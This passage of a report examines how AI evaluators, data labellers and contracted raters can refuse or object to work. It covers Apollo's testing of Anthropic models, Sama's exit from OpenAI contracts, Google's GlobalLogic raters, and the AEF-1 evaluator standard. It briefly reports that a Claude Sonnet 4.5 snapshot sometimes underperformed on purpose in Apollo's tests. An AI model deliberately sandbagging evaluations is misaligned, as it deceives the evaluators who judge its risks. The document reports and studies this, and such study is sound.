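Anthropic kept working with Apollo after the advice became public. Within four months, Apollo had tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported that a snapshot sometimes underperformed on purpose. Anthropic then invited Apollo to test Opus 4.6. That attempt was inconclusive, but Anthropic wrote afterward that it was still interested in working with Apollo. Anthropic evidently tolerates some public criticism from evaluators, which is more tolerance than OpenAI showed Labenz in 2022.

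But Apollo's advice was easy to accept. It concerned an unfinished model with a fault that Anthropic had already noticed and wanted to fix anyway, since few customers want a model that will help with almost any crime. Apollo had also said that the snapshot couldn't cause a catastrophe. The main harm to Anthropic was some bad publicity, and it could announce the repairs in the same document as the objection. The withheld verdict on Opus 4.6 did even less harm. It would be a much harder test of Anthropic's tolerance if an evaluator advised against releasing a finished model shortly before its launch, for reasons the company rejected.

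Apollo's list has no Claude model after Opus 4.6, although it includes three later OpenAI models and one from Meta. Anthropic may have stopped asking Apollo to test its models, or Apollo may have wanted better tests before doing so again. The gap is weak evidence of a falling-out, because the list also omits Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic later invited Apollo to test that model's successor.

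## Sama's early end to its work for OpenAI

Apollo and METR could only advise Anthropic, but a vendor can stop supplying a developer. Sama, a vendor with headquarters in California and a large office in Nairobi, stopped working for OpenAI in early 2022, about eight months before its contracts were due to end. Sama says it did so after OpenAI sent instructions that mentioned illegal images.

Perrigo (2023) investigated the episode for TIME in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, using hundreds of pages of internal documents from both companies and anonymous interviews with four Sama employees.

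### The text contracts

OpenAI wanted a filter, later built into ChatGPT, that could recognise violent, hateful and sexually abusive text, and it needed people to label examples to train it. In November 2021 it began sending Sama tens of thousands of passages. Under three contracts worth about $200,000 in total, Sama put roughly three dozen workers into three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

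Sama and its employees describe the job differently. Employees told Perrigo that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. Perrigo calculated that workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while Sama said they made between $1.46 and $3.74. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, which Sama said also had to cover its other costs. All four employees said that the work had scarred them mentally and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time.

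OpenAI said it had understood that Sama's workers could opt out of any work without penalty. But the most junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, earned a basic salary of about $170 a month plus about $70 because the material was explicit. A labeller who opted out and did ordinary work instead would presumably have lost the $70, which would in effect have been a penalty.

### The image pilot

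In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot project for OpenAI, collecting sexual and violent images. The project seems to have been unrelated to ChatGPT. OpenAI didn't tell Perrigo exactly what the images were for, but said that labelling harmful images was a necessary step in making its tools safer.

Sama delivered a sample of 1,400 images, for which OpenAI paid $787.50, or about 56 cents each. According to a billing document that Perrigo reviewed, some were labeled C4, OpenAI's internal label for child sexual abuse. US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess or distribute such images, with no general exception for companies that use them to build filters.

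Sama said that its agreement to collect images did not mention illegal content, and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" referring to "some illegal categories" only after the work had begun. Sama's East Africa team raised the matter with executives, who ended the pilot and gave notice that Sama would end all its other work for OpenAI. Sama also admitted that the staff handling the request had not vetted it properly, and said it had dismissed some people as a result.

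OpenAI says there was a miscommunication. It says it "never intended" for anyone to collect C4 images, tells its own employees to avoid them, and made this clear as soon as Sama raised the problem.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI didn't deny that its instructions had mentioned the category. It could have listed C4 among its labels so that Sama would know what to leave out, and someone at Sama could have read the list as an order. Or an OpenAI employee may have asked for the images without the company's approval.

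The documents partly support Sama, showing that it delivered the images, that OpenAI paid, and that somebody had classified part of the batch as C4. C4 was OpenAI's own label, so Sama had presumably got it from OpenAI. But Perrigo doesn't quote the additional instructions, and a bill can't show whether OpenAI asked for everything on it or whether the classification was correct. OpenAI first confirmed that the batch included C4 images, then said that it had never opened the files and couldn't confirm what was in them. Its first statement may just have repeated Sama's labels.

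### Why Sama ended the text work too

The illegal category explains why Sama dropped the pilot, but it doesn't explain as well why Sama also dropped the text contracts, which its staff had been working on for months.

Another likely reason is bad publicity. On February 14, 2022, TIME reported that Sama's moderators for Facebook watched videos of killings and abuse for as little as $1.50 an hour. Three days later Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, told senior colleagues that the company would be "winding down the OpenAI work". Four employees said their managers had given the article as the reason. One recalled being told that Sama didn't want to expose its staff to such content again.

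Sama later told the Guardian that it had left for yet another reason, to concentrate on its "core competency" of labelling data for computer vision (Rowe 2023, *Kenya*). That could explain why it ended the text contracts, but it's an odd reason to abandon a project about images.

All of these reasons could have played a part. A company already in trouble over one disturbing contract has more reason to drop another when the client's instructions raise a legal problem. But Sama didn't announce its exit from the Facebook work, which was just as disturbing, until January 2023, almost a year after deciding to leave OpenAI. The Facebook contract was worth $3.9 million, so Sama had much less money to lose by ending the OpenAI contracts.

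### Who paid for the refusal

Sama didn't receive the full $200,000. OpenAI valued the contracts at about $150,000 over the whole partnership, so Sama may have given up around $50,000 in revenue, a small sum for a company that also worked for Google and Microsoft.

Human resources staff told the labellers the news in late February. "We replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families," one of them told Perrigo. Sama moved most of them to projects without the $70 bonus, and the others lost their jobs. For a junior labeller who stayed, losing the bonus cut total pay of $240 by nearly 30%.

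Alex Kairu, one of the labellers, got an offer to label pictures of cars, but his mental health was deteriorating and he wished someone had asked how he was coping. Richard Mathenge, who led one of the teams, told Rowe they felt they had been left without an income while dealing with serious trauma. Sama says it gave everyone full notice and the chance to join another project.

Sama's executives decided to end the work early, and there is no sign that they lost any pay as a result. The labellers had no say in the decision and bore most of the personal harm. They hadn't written OpenAI's instructions and weren't the ones who failed to vet them, and Sama says it objected to something other than the text they were labelling.

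Sama's refusal was still justified. Nobody should collect illegal images so that colleagues on another project can keep a bonus, and ending the text work spared the labellers more of the material that had harmed them. But Sama could have refused without making them bear so much of the loss. Paying the bonus to all three dozen workers for the remaining eight months would have cost about $20,000. Sama could also have ended only the pilot and let each labeller choose whether to continue with the text.

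### Refusal by a vendor and by a worker

If a single labeller refuses a task, the vendor can give it to another worker, but a vendor that refuses can halt a whole project, at least until the developer finds another supplier. OpenAI doesn't disclose which vendors it uses, so outsiders can't tell whether someone else took over the image work.

When a vendor refuses work, it decides for workers who might have chosen differently, so Sama's decision to stop is poor evidence that its labellers had objected. Some of them evidently wanted to continue even though they found the work harmful, because they were comparing it with lower pay or no job. Their wish to continue is therefore poor evidence that they thought the work acceptable.

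The right to refuse work does little to protect workers who don't know what the job involves. CMSWire's *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Traumatized Him* reports that Mathenge joined Sama to label images for self-driving cars, and that the company transferred him to OpenAI's project when that work ended. According to Truthout's *Kenyan Workers Who Trained ChatGPT Demand Govt Investigate Work Conditions*, he and three colleagues later complained that their temporary contracts hadn't adequately described the work. The FrontierMath mathematicians had a similar problem when nobody told them who the client was, but they didn't depend on the work for their living.

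Workers also need to be able to refuse tasks without losing money. Targets make this difficult even when a company allows people to skip tasks, because a worker who stops to object may look slow. A moderator quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* described losing bonuses over performance scores.

### The union and the petition

Former Sama labellers have since tried to change the conditions of such work. In May 2023 Mathenge was among 150 African AI workers who voted to form a union, according to TIME. That July he, Kairu and two others petitioned Kenya's National Assembly to investigate Sama and similar companies. They also asked for a law on the outsourcing of harmful technology work, and for exposure to harmful content to be recognised as an occupational hazard. That recognition would give labellers a much stronger case for refusing such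 tasks than unpleasantness alone, though the petitioners didn't ask for a right to refuse.

OpenAI said in ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition* that people should do this work "humanely and willingly", and that it had its own ethical and wellness standards for annotators. OpenAI didn't answer the petitioners' specific claims. If it wants people to do the work willingly, it should care whether they can turn it down. In 2023 it told Perrigo that pay and mental health support were Sama's responsibility.

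The petition seems to have made little progress. It isn't among the 87 entries in the Kenyan National Assembly's *Petitions Tracker 2025* (2025), which was current as of July 1, 2025, two years after the workers filed the petition. Its status in 2026 is unclear.

Other workers have organised since then. The Data Labelers Association, a Nairobi group with about 800 members, told AFP that it was preparing a code of conduct for the big labelling platforms. In November 2026 The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, called for compensation for data workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*).

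### The lawsuits against Meta and Sama

The main court cases concern Facebook moderators, who reviewed users' posts rather than the output of AI models. But the cases could decide whether a technology company is legally responsible for the treatment of workers it hires through a vendor.

Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts for Sama, sued in 2022, alleging that Sama had sacked him for trying to form a union. About 185 others sued in 2023 after losing their jobs. They allege that Majorel, which took over the work, refused to consider them for jobs. Meta argued that it wasn't their employer and that Kenyan courts had no power over it. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that the cases could go ahead, according to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*. But the judges rejected a lower court's order that would have suspended the dismissals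 and kept the moderators on full pay until the case ended. Workers who challenge a dismissal may therefore go without those wages for years while their case continues.

The moderators' case has moved slowly. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported that a judge had postponed rulings due in February 2026. In April, allAfrica reported that the court had ruled in the moderators' favour, but the only order the report described required a Meta executive to appear for cross-examination. According to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026), the case was back in court on October 19 and the moderators' claims were still unproven.

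Another suit, by 30 former moderators, is more relevant to refusal. One of them accuses Meta and Sama of dismissing anyone who did not comply, Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

### A bill to make vendors solely liable

Kenya's parliament may limit what future workers can gain from these cases. Two months after the Court of Appeal's ruling, the government proposed a bill that would make outsourcing firms responsible for any claim by their employees. Workers could still sue Sama but not Meta, according to *Kenya*, an analysis by SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit that studies multinational companies. President William Ruto told Sama's representatives at a public meeting that nobody would take them to court again, even though the bill would leave Sama open to lawsuits. Meta denies having lobbied for the bill.

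The Oversight Lab and 35 other petitioners asked the High Court to stop the bill. Radio Generation's *High Court rules Business Laws (Amendment) Bill challenge is premature* reports that a judge dismissed the case in June 2026 because parliament was still considering the bill. In July the bill was at its second reading in the National Assembly and still needed the president's assent, according to The Standard's *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*.

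If the bill passes, a developer will have less reason to care whether a vendor's workers can refuse a task. The developer would still choose the material and set the budget, but the vendor would face the lawsuits. A vendor could respond by refusing more dangerous work, as Sama did, or by insisting on enough money to protect people who opt out. But vendors compete for contracts, and clients can take their work elsewhere. According to SOMO, Meta's moderation work has already moved to Ghana.

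## Google's contracted raters and the right to skip a task

A dispute like the one in Kenya over who answers for a vendor's workers has also arisen in the United States, where thousands of people employed by other companies rate the answers of Google's AI models. In December 2024 Google reportedly told one of its vendors, GlobalLogic, that raters should stop skipping tasks outside their expertise. Over the next year GlobalLogic fired three workers who had spoken up about working conditions, and more than 200 raters were laid off. Most of the open conflict was about pay and job security. Some GlobalLogic raters had ethical doubts about the work, but none is publicly known to have lost a job for refusing a task on ethical grounds.

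### Who employs the raters and who instructs them

Google contracts with GlobalLogic, a company owned by the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi. Fraizer (2025) reported in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* that raters who came through GlobalLogic's staffing agencies earned only about two-thirds of their colleagues' wages after the agencies took their cut.

Ricardo Levario, who had spent almost a decade working in elementary schools, joined in May 2023 as one of the first 25 "super raters". Super raters usually have a master's degree or doctorate and earn $20 or more an hour, while generalist raters start at $16. Levario graded and rewrote AI answers and drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products. GlobalLogic had about 1,800 raters by January 2025 and about 1,400 by May, after hundreds of layoffs. The total across all of Google's vendors isn't public, but Shannon Wait,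 an organiser with the Alphabet Workers Union, thinks it may be as high as 12,000.

Raters support Google's engineers on particular projects, and Google sets at least some of the rules for rating, including the one on skipping. GlobalLogic hires, disciplines and dismisses the raters. *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) quotes Google as saying, "These individuals are employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet" (Google's parent company). Google also said that Hitachi was responsible for their employment conditions and that Google audits suppliers against its code of conduct.

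That division of responsibility works poorly for a rule about skipping prompts. When Google forbids raters to skip certain prompts, it sets a condition of their work, even if GlobalLogic enforces the rule. A rater who objects has to complain to a manager who didn't write the rule and probably can't change it.

In April 2026, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that enforces workers' right to organise, rejected Google's position for a different group of contractors. It ruled that Google and the subcontractor Accenture Flex jointly employed some writers and design analysts and had to bargain with their union, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026). Google plans to appeal (Smith, *Google Will Appeal NLRB's Joint Employer Ruling*, 2026). A court nullified a similar January 2025 ruling, about another group,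 after about three months. If the courts uphold the new ruling, GlobalLogic's raters would have a better argument that Google should bargain with them too, perhaps about when they may skip a task.

### The change to the skip rule

Before December 2024, the guidelines told raters to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which summarises a TechCrunch report on internal guidance, quotes the new version: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters now had to judge the parts they understood and note that they didn't know the field. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form.

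One rater objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the task to someone better. Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, which they can judge without knowing the subject. It said their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but, taken together, help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new wording wouldn't necessarily change the accuracy of Gemini, Google's AI assistant, because raters were supposed to assess only what they understood.

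This is a reasonable defence of the ratings if someone at Google reads the notes and discounts the scores accordingly. But Thubron reports in *Google lays off 200 AI contractors without warning amid worker disputes* that some raters' jobs included editing or rewriting Gemini's answers. The defence is weaker for that work, because someone who rewrites a medical answer can't deal only with its format.

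The old rule was about competence, but it also let raters avoid some ethical difficulties. *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army*, Tangermann's summary of a Guardian investigation, describes a rater who had to work on answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer while under pressure to go faster. She pictured someone newly diagnosed with the disease googling the text she was editing. A rater without medical training could once have skipped such a prompt in the hope that it would reach someone qualified, but now has to score what they can and trust that somebody reads the note.

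Raters elsewhere also get work they aren't prepared for. In the survey of US data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% said they were regularly given tasks they weren't adequately trained for. More than half of those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time felt it was often too short for accurate work.

### Hateful, sexual and violent material

The remaining exception for harmful content protects raters only if somebody warns them and gives them the consent form. Rachael Sawyer joined GlobalLogic in 2024 and helped train Google's AI to filter out hateful and violent material, including child sexual abuse material. She told the Guardian that neither her job title nor the job description mentioned content moderation, and that nobody asked her to sign a consent form when she started.

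Sawyer later received a waiver acknowledging that the work could damage her mental health, and decided not to sign it. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic seems to have let the matter go, but conditions stayed the same. Sawyer didn't refuse the work itself, so her case doesn't show whether a rater could avoid the material and keep the job.

A consent form can ask raters for permission and give other work to those who refuse, or it can merely record that they know the risks, which mainly protects the company. The waiver Fraizer describes sounds more like the second kind. In Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter*, addressed to executives at GlobalLogic and Google, raters complained that the forms "contained implicit job security threats" and that most of them got no extra mental health support. The letter doesn't quote the forms, but if they did contain such threats, a signature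 would be poor evidence of consent.

Google has published minimum wellness standards for suppliers whose workers review graphic, violent or sexual content for its products, and it expects those suppliers to provide safe and healthy working conditions. The standards define the work by the content people review, so Sawyer's project seems to be covered whatever her job title was. If GlobalLogic assigned her this work without warning, as she alleges, that would be hard to reconcile with the standards.

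Raters can also object to the standard they have to apply. The Guardian reported in 2025 that new guidelines let Google's models repeat slurs or sexual material that a user had typed, but not generate them. Around the end of 2024, Google had also updated the public rules for its AI tools to add exceptions for some educational, artistic, journalistic and academic uses. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* said the update introduced no new policies and didn't change enforcement. Those rules are for users, so they don't establish what raters had to accept.

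There are good arguments for letting a model repeat a slur, for example when it translates a historical document. But a rater who thinks a model should never do so would have to approve answers they consider wrong, because the reported exceptions to the skip rule don't cover that kind of disagreement.

### Research on distress among red-teamers and raters

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), another version of the article by Gillespie and colleagues, notes that there has been little empirical research on the psychological effects of red-teaming. It cites one study of content workers, in which red-teamers, moderators and data labellers faced similar psychological challenges.

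Much of the other evidence comes from content moderation. Some moderators have developed post-traumatic stress disorder or secondary traumatic stress, which comes from exposure to other people's trauma. Their difficulties can last long after the job ends. Prolonged exposure may also change people's beliefs and increase their risk of physical illness and substance abuse. These findings are good reason to expect harm to raters who do similar work, but they don't establish how many raters are harmed or how badly.

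Red-teamers face a further difficulty because, unlike moderators, they help produce the material. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that good testing depends on a tester's own experiences, expertise and identity. For example, someone who has suffered racist abuse may know which insults a filter will miss, which gives the developer the most reason to ask that person to write them. The same person may also have the most reason to decline, because those insults may be the most painful for them to write.

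The article argues that red-teamers should be able to do this work without lasting psychological harm, and looks for protective practices in four other professions. Actors play malicious people, as red-teamers do. Mental health professionals must come to terms with their own part in possible harm, conflict photographers document terrible things, and moderators review them repeatedly. It covers what individuals can do for themselves as well as what organisations should change, because organisations reform slowly and workers need help now.

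These proposals rest on analogy. An actor's way of leaving a role behind after a performance might help a red-teamer who feels shaken after writing something cruel, though researchers would have to test that. It would do less for someone who thinks nobody should write the prompt, because that person needs to be able to decline.

### What it costs to decline

Workers can lose money by skipping a task even when they are allowed to. Sama's labellers had a bonus at stake, and many US data workers may face unpaid waiting. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. If a rater without such pay skips a disturbing task and no other is available, they earn nothing until the next one arrives. The survey covered workers at several vendors, so GlobalLogic's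 raters may be better off in this respect.

Accepting the task can cost money too. Only 23% of respondents had health insurance through their employer, so some who needed therapy might have to pay for it themselves.

Performance scores add to the pressure on content moderators at GlobalLogic, who have to be 97% accurate. Fraizer reports that they also are not allowed to ask one another too many questions, which makes that target harder to meet.

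### The dismissals and the labour complaints

The workers GlobalLogic fired in early 2025 had objected to their pay and conditions. On January 21, Levario and other union members used the company's social channels to send all 1,800 colleagues a survey about both. Two weeks later, GlobalLogic restricted the channels. At a staff meeting, a manager encouraged raters to share memes and chat about films and pets, but said "money and days off" were not suitable topics to share with everyone.

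Levario filed a whistleblower complaint with Hitachi the next day. On the Monday, GlobalLogic's head of human resources replied at 8:59 a.m., and by 1 p.m. Levario had lost his job. He told Eidelson that the company accused him of violating the new policy on social channels.

GlobalLogic then summoned Michael Bailey, another super rater, to a disciplinary meeting about his efforts to rally colleagues. He recorded the meeting with consent and shared the recording in a private chat for union members. A team leader got into the chat and saw the recording, and GlobalLogic fired Bailey too. The company fired a third worker after she warned colleagues that taking on management duties could affect their ability to join the union.

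The recording of the staff meeting is strong evidence for the union. Under US labour law, an employer can sometimes restrict talk during working hours, but if it allows chat about pets, it must also allow chat about working conditions. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer, so any other reasons it had for the dismissals aren't public.

The union filed a charge with the NLRB. A charge is an accusation that the agency investigates. If the agency finds merit in the charge, it can prosecute the employer before one of its own judges. It can order an employer to change its policies or reinstate workers with back pay, but it can't impose punitive damages.

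The NLRB's case pages give no outcome for the charges against GlobalLogic:

- The union filed *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025) on February 18, 2025, alleging retaliation and coercive rules. It was still open in December 2025.
- The union filed *GlobalLogic and Digitive as Joint Employer/GlobalLogic and Hitachi as Joint Employer* (2025) on March 7, alleging retaliation and surveillance. It was open in February 2026.
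- On May 30 the union filed a second case titled *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025), about a discharge. It was open in April 2026.
- An individual filed *Global Logic Inc* (2025) on December 12, alleging retaliation and coercive rules. It was open in late November 2026, but the NLRB doesn't specify whether it concerns Google's raters.

The board couldn't rule on cases for part of 2025 because President Trump had fired a member, leaving it without a quorum. The lack of a quorum can't explain the whole delay, since the board had enough members to rule against Google in April 2026. A fired rater who needed the income could hardly have waited for a decision.

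### The layoffs of more than 200 raters

Later in 2025, more than 200 people working on Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning, according to Thubron, summarising WIRED's reporting. Some learned that their project was being reduced in a "ramp-down". Some contractors believe GlobalLogic was retaliating for the protests over pay and conditions and the attempt to unionise. Google again replied that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were the employers, and said it audits the companies it works with.

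Retaliation is possible, but the evidence is weaker than for the individual dismissals. Internal documents that WIRED saw suggest that GlobalLogic may have been using its raters to train an AI system to do the rating, which would be an ordinary commercial reason to cut staff. Other companies were cutting similar jobs at the time. Elon Musk's xAI laid off 500 people who annotated data for its Grok model, and the data company Scale AI cut about 200 staff and 500 contractors. Thubron gives no figures on whether union supporters were more likely than their colleagues to lose their jobs.

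GlobalLogic had also ordered raters in Austin, Texas, back to the office in July. Some couldn't comply for health or financial reasons and had to resign. Such an order can drive out troublesome workers without anyone firing them, but it also removes many who never complained.

### Complaints about pay and complaints about the work

In their letter to GlobalLogic and Google, the raters demanded standard pay bands, paid leave and job security. They didn't ask for a right to refuse tasks or a return to the old skip rule. The complaint about the sensitive-content forms appears only in an appendix, as evidence of uncertain employment.

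The raters may still have had ethical concerns. A union has good reason to campaign on what most members agree on, and nearly everyone wants holiday pay, while raters may disagree about which answers a model should give. One GlobalLogic rater told the Guardian that they had no idea how or why Google was using their work. Another described the product as an AI model the world doesn't need, but neither seems to have refused a task.

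In an earlier case, in May 2023, Appen, another Google vendor, fired six raters who had spoken publicly about both their working conditions and the danger of faulty AI products developed under those conditions. One of them, Ed Stackhouse, had written to a US Senate hearing on AI. Appen blamed "business conditions", but the raters said the company was desperate to hire, according to the Alphabet Workers Union's *Workers Behind Google Search & Bard Results Illegally Fired for Speaking Out* (2023). The union filed NLRB charges against Google and Appen as joint employers on June 14.

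Nine days later Appen told the raters it would reinstate them with back pay. Alphabet Workers Union's *Huge Win for Google Workers Union* (2023) credits collective action and mentions no NLRB ruling, so Appen may have given way before the agency ruled. The charges alleged retaliation for organising, a ban on discussing the dismissals publicly, and threats that wages might fall if the raters unionised. They didn't claim a right to warn the public about faulty AI. A rater who had complained only about the AI might have had a much weaker case.

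## The limits evaluators set for themselves, and who pays them

Unlike Google's raters, who worked under rules written by others, evaluation organisations can decide which terms they will accept before starting a job, and some have published their conditions. On December 4, 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published a shared set called AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, founded the Forum and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

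AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results. It covers access to the model, conflicts of interest, the evaluator's control over its own analysis, openness about methods, and the handling of sensitive information.

### How SecureBio applies the standard

SecureBio helped write AEF-1. Its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* explains how SecureBio meets each part of the standard and adds some rules of its own. To see how these rules would work in a disagreement, suppose SecureBio tests the invented model from earlier, which helps beginners grow a dangerous virus. The developer thinks its filter is strong enough, and SecureBio doesn't.

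An evaluator and a developer may first disagree about which version of a model to test. SecureBio asks for a snapshot as close as possible to the version the public will use, as well as a helpful-only version. It can't force the developer to provide either, but if it thinks its access was inadequate, it says so in its public report and explains how this likely affected its judgment of the risk. The developer would have to provide the helpful-only version or let readers know that SecureBio never saw it.

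The rules on conflicts of interest should stop the developer from using money to influence SecureBio's conclusions. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), a critical review of AEF-1, quotes a clause that bars the developer from having "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. Evaluators must also disclose potential conflicts, and publish and follow a policy on them. SecureBio never accepts funding that depends on its results, so the developer would owe any agreed fee even if it disliked the report, though it could decide not to hire SecureBio again.

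SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and write-up of its public reports. If a developer said the sentence "the filter is too weak" was a factual error, SecureBio could correct any wrong figures and keep the sentence.

SecureBio also discloses which tests it ran, the tools and settings it used, and the model's scores. If SecureBio and the developer disagreed, this would help an outside biologist work out whether they had different results or had drawn different conclusions from the same ones. Where it considers disclosure appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. Readers could then compare the two reports and see if the developer had quoted only the reassuring findings.

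The developer sees SecureBio's report before publication and can flag confidential business information for removal. It may not remove results to hide the model's performance or an unfavourable finding. SecureBio tells readers whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. It also withholds some biological details because they could help someone cause harm.

### When the trade secret is also the finding

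SecureBio's redaction rule works well if confidential information and unfavourable findings are easy to tell apart. The two were not easy to tell apart in METR's heavily redacted November 2026 report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that details about what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

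Both reasons are plausible, and the second is a safety argument. But the cause of the speedup was also part of the evidence for METR's conclusions about risk. Under SecureBio's rule, Anthropic could have called the same passage confidential business information while an evaluator called it a finding, and the rule doesn't name anyone to settle the disagreement.

### SecureBio's right to decline

SecureBio reserves the right to modify or decline an evaluation if the protections against harmful use of its testing are inadequate. The tests themselves are hazardous, because hard questions about dangerous biology, with the correct answers, could help train a model to be better at it. SecureBio therefore forbids developers to train on its tests. When it runs private tests for developers, it generally doesn't share the solutions, and it reports only summary scores so that a developer can't work on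 individual questions.

SecureBio also keeps a separate set of questions that no outsider sees. If a model did much better on the ordinary questions than on the secret ones, SecureBio would have reason to suspect that the ordinary ones had leaked into the model's training data.

Suppose the developer disputes the virus result and asks for every question and answer to check the scoring. That's a reasonable request from a company accused of having a weak filter, but SecureBio could refuse or offer a less dangerous sample. Under this clause, SecureBio could also turn down a developer whose security it didn't trust.

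The clause covers misuse of the testing rather than every moral objection, so it wouldn't obviously help an evaluator who trusted the developer with the questions but thought the model should never exist. SecureBio doesn't need a clause to turn down such a job before signing a contract, but once it has signed, its right to stop depends on what the developer agreed to.

SecureBio's publication rule has the same weakness, since its principles don't bind developers. SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish its review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. If Anthropic refused, SecureBio could break the contract or stay silent. Its principles allow silence because SecureBio promises a report only where disclosure is appropriate. Anthropic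 has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review, so SecureBio has something to gain from a review that Anthropic likes, even though no fee depends on the findings. There's no sign that this has influenced SecureBio, which published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report.

### Conflicts of interest that the checklist misses

An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to drop an objection to its plans. AEF-1's checklist covers people who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. As Bak-Coleman points out, someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually look further back. PNAS, for example, counts competing interests from the 48 months before submission.

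One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic around the time of the November 2026 assessment, and METR still recorded no simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, so METR was more open than the checklist required.

AEF-1 is also lenient about competitors. OpenAI could control an evaluator that tests Anthropic's models without breaking the clause on organisational and financial control, though the evaluator would have to disclose any shares OpenAI held in it. Goodfire may be a loose example of the reverse, because Anthropic invested in it in April 2025 and it became one of OpenAI's outside assessors in November 2026. Nothing public shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire or still owns the shares. American heart associations are stricter with the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panellist with ties to a competing manufacturer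 can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations affected.

Some evaluators have stricter policies than AEF-1 seems to require. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* bars staff from evaluating a developer's systems if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse or dependent. A sibling's shares wouldn't automatically bar someone, although staff must report potential conflicts more generally. The policy also requires Transluce to disclose money from the developer's immediate competitors.

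### What happens to an evaluator that breaks the standard

More than 200 researchers have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter that cites Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters of the AEF-1 standard. The Forum has twelve member organisations, according to Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). No public case shows what happens to a member that breaks the standard, and the Forum doesn't appear to have announced any penalty. Its letter calls for conditions like those in AEF-1 to be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced", which suggests enforcement is mostly still to come.

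For now the main deterrent is embarrassment, which works only if somebody notices the breach. If a member let a developer delete a bad score and then filled in the checklist without disclosing it, readers could not tell. The other members might suspect something, but to say so they would have to criticise a colleague in a small field where many organisations have people in common.

A shared standard can still make it easier for an evaluator to object. An evaluator that refuses to remove a finding may seem less stubborn if it can point to a rule its competitors have also accepted. The standard also makes it harder for a developer to take the job to another member with lower standards. That protection disappears if a capable evaluator outside the Forum accepts the developer's terms.

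### What professional codes require

Many people who test AI work in computing, and the largest professional society in that field, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), has a code of ethics for all its members. Under the current version, from 2018, members must report signs of risks that might result in harm. If leaders don't act, the code says "it may be necessary to 'blow the whistle'", but it also says that careless reports can do harm. Members should keep information confidential unless it is evidence of a violation of the law, an organisation's rules or the code itself. Even then, they should disclose it only to appropriate authorities.

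For the evaluator in the virus example, the code would support an appeal to the developer's management and perhaps to a regulator, but it would give much less support to a warning sent straight to hospitals. The code also permits members to break a rule they consider unethical, provided they first think about challenging it through existing channels, consider the consequences and accept responsibility for what they do. This provision fits Labenz's dilemma at OpenAI fairly well. It wouldn't have protected him, though, because the ACM can expel members for violating the code but has no power to stop a developer from cutting off an evaluator.

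Codes for algorithm auditors deal more with independence. ForHumanity, a nonprofit that writes audit criteria for AI systems and certifies auditors, doesn't let a firm audit a company that it helped prepare for the audit. Its criteria have yes-or-no answers, so an auditor can justify refusing to certify a system by pointing to a criterion the company hasn't met. An organisation that tests a new model for dangerous abilities rarely has such a list, so it has to argue that a risk is too high, and the developer can dispute that.

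Accountants have the most detailed instructions. Under an international code in force since 2017, an auditor who suspects that a client is breaking the law has to raise it with the right level of management and, where appropriate, the board. If the response is inadequate, the auditor has to consider telling a public authority. Unless the law forbids that disclosure, making it in good faith doesn't breach confidentiality under the code. The auditor may also withdraw, but withdrawing doesn't replace the other steps. If the next auditor asks, the previous one generally has to pass on what it knows about the suspected offence.

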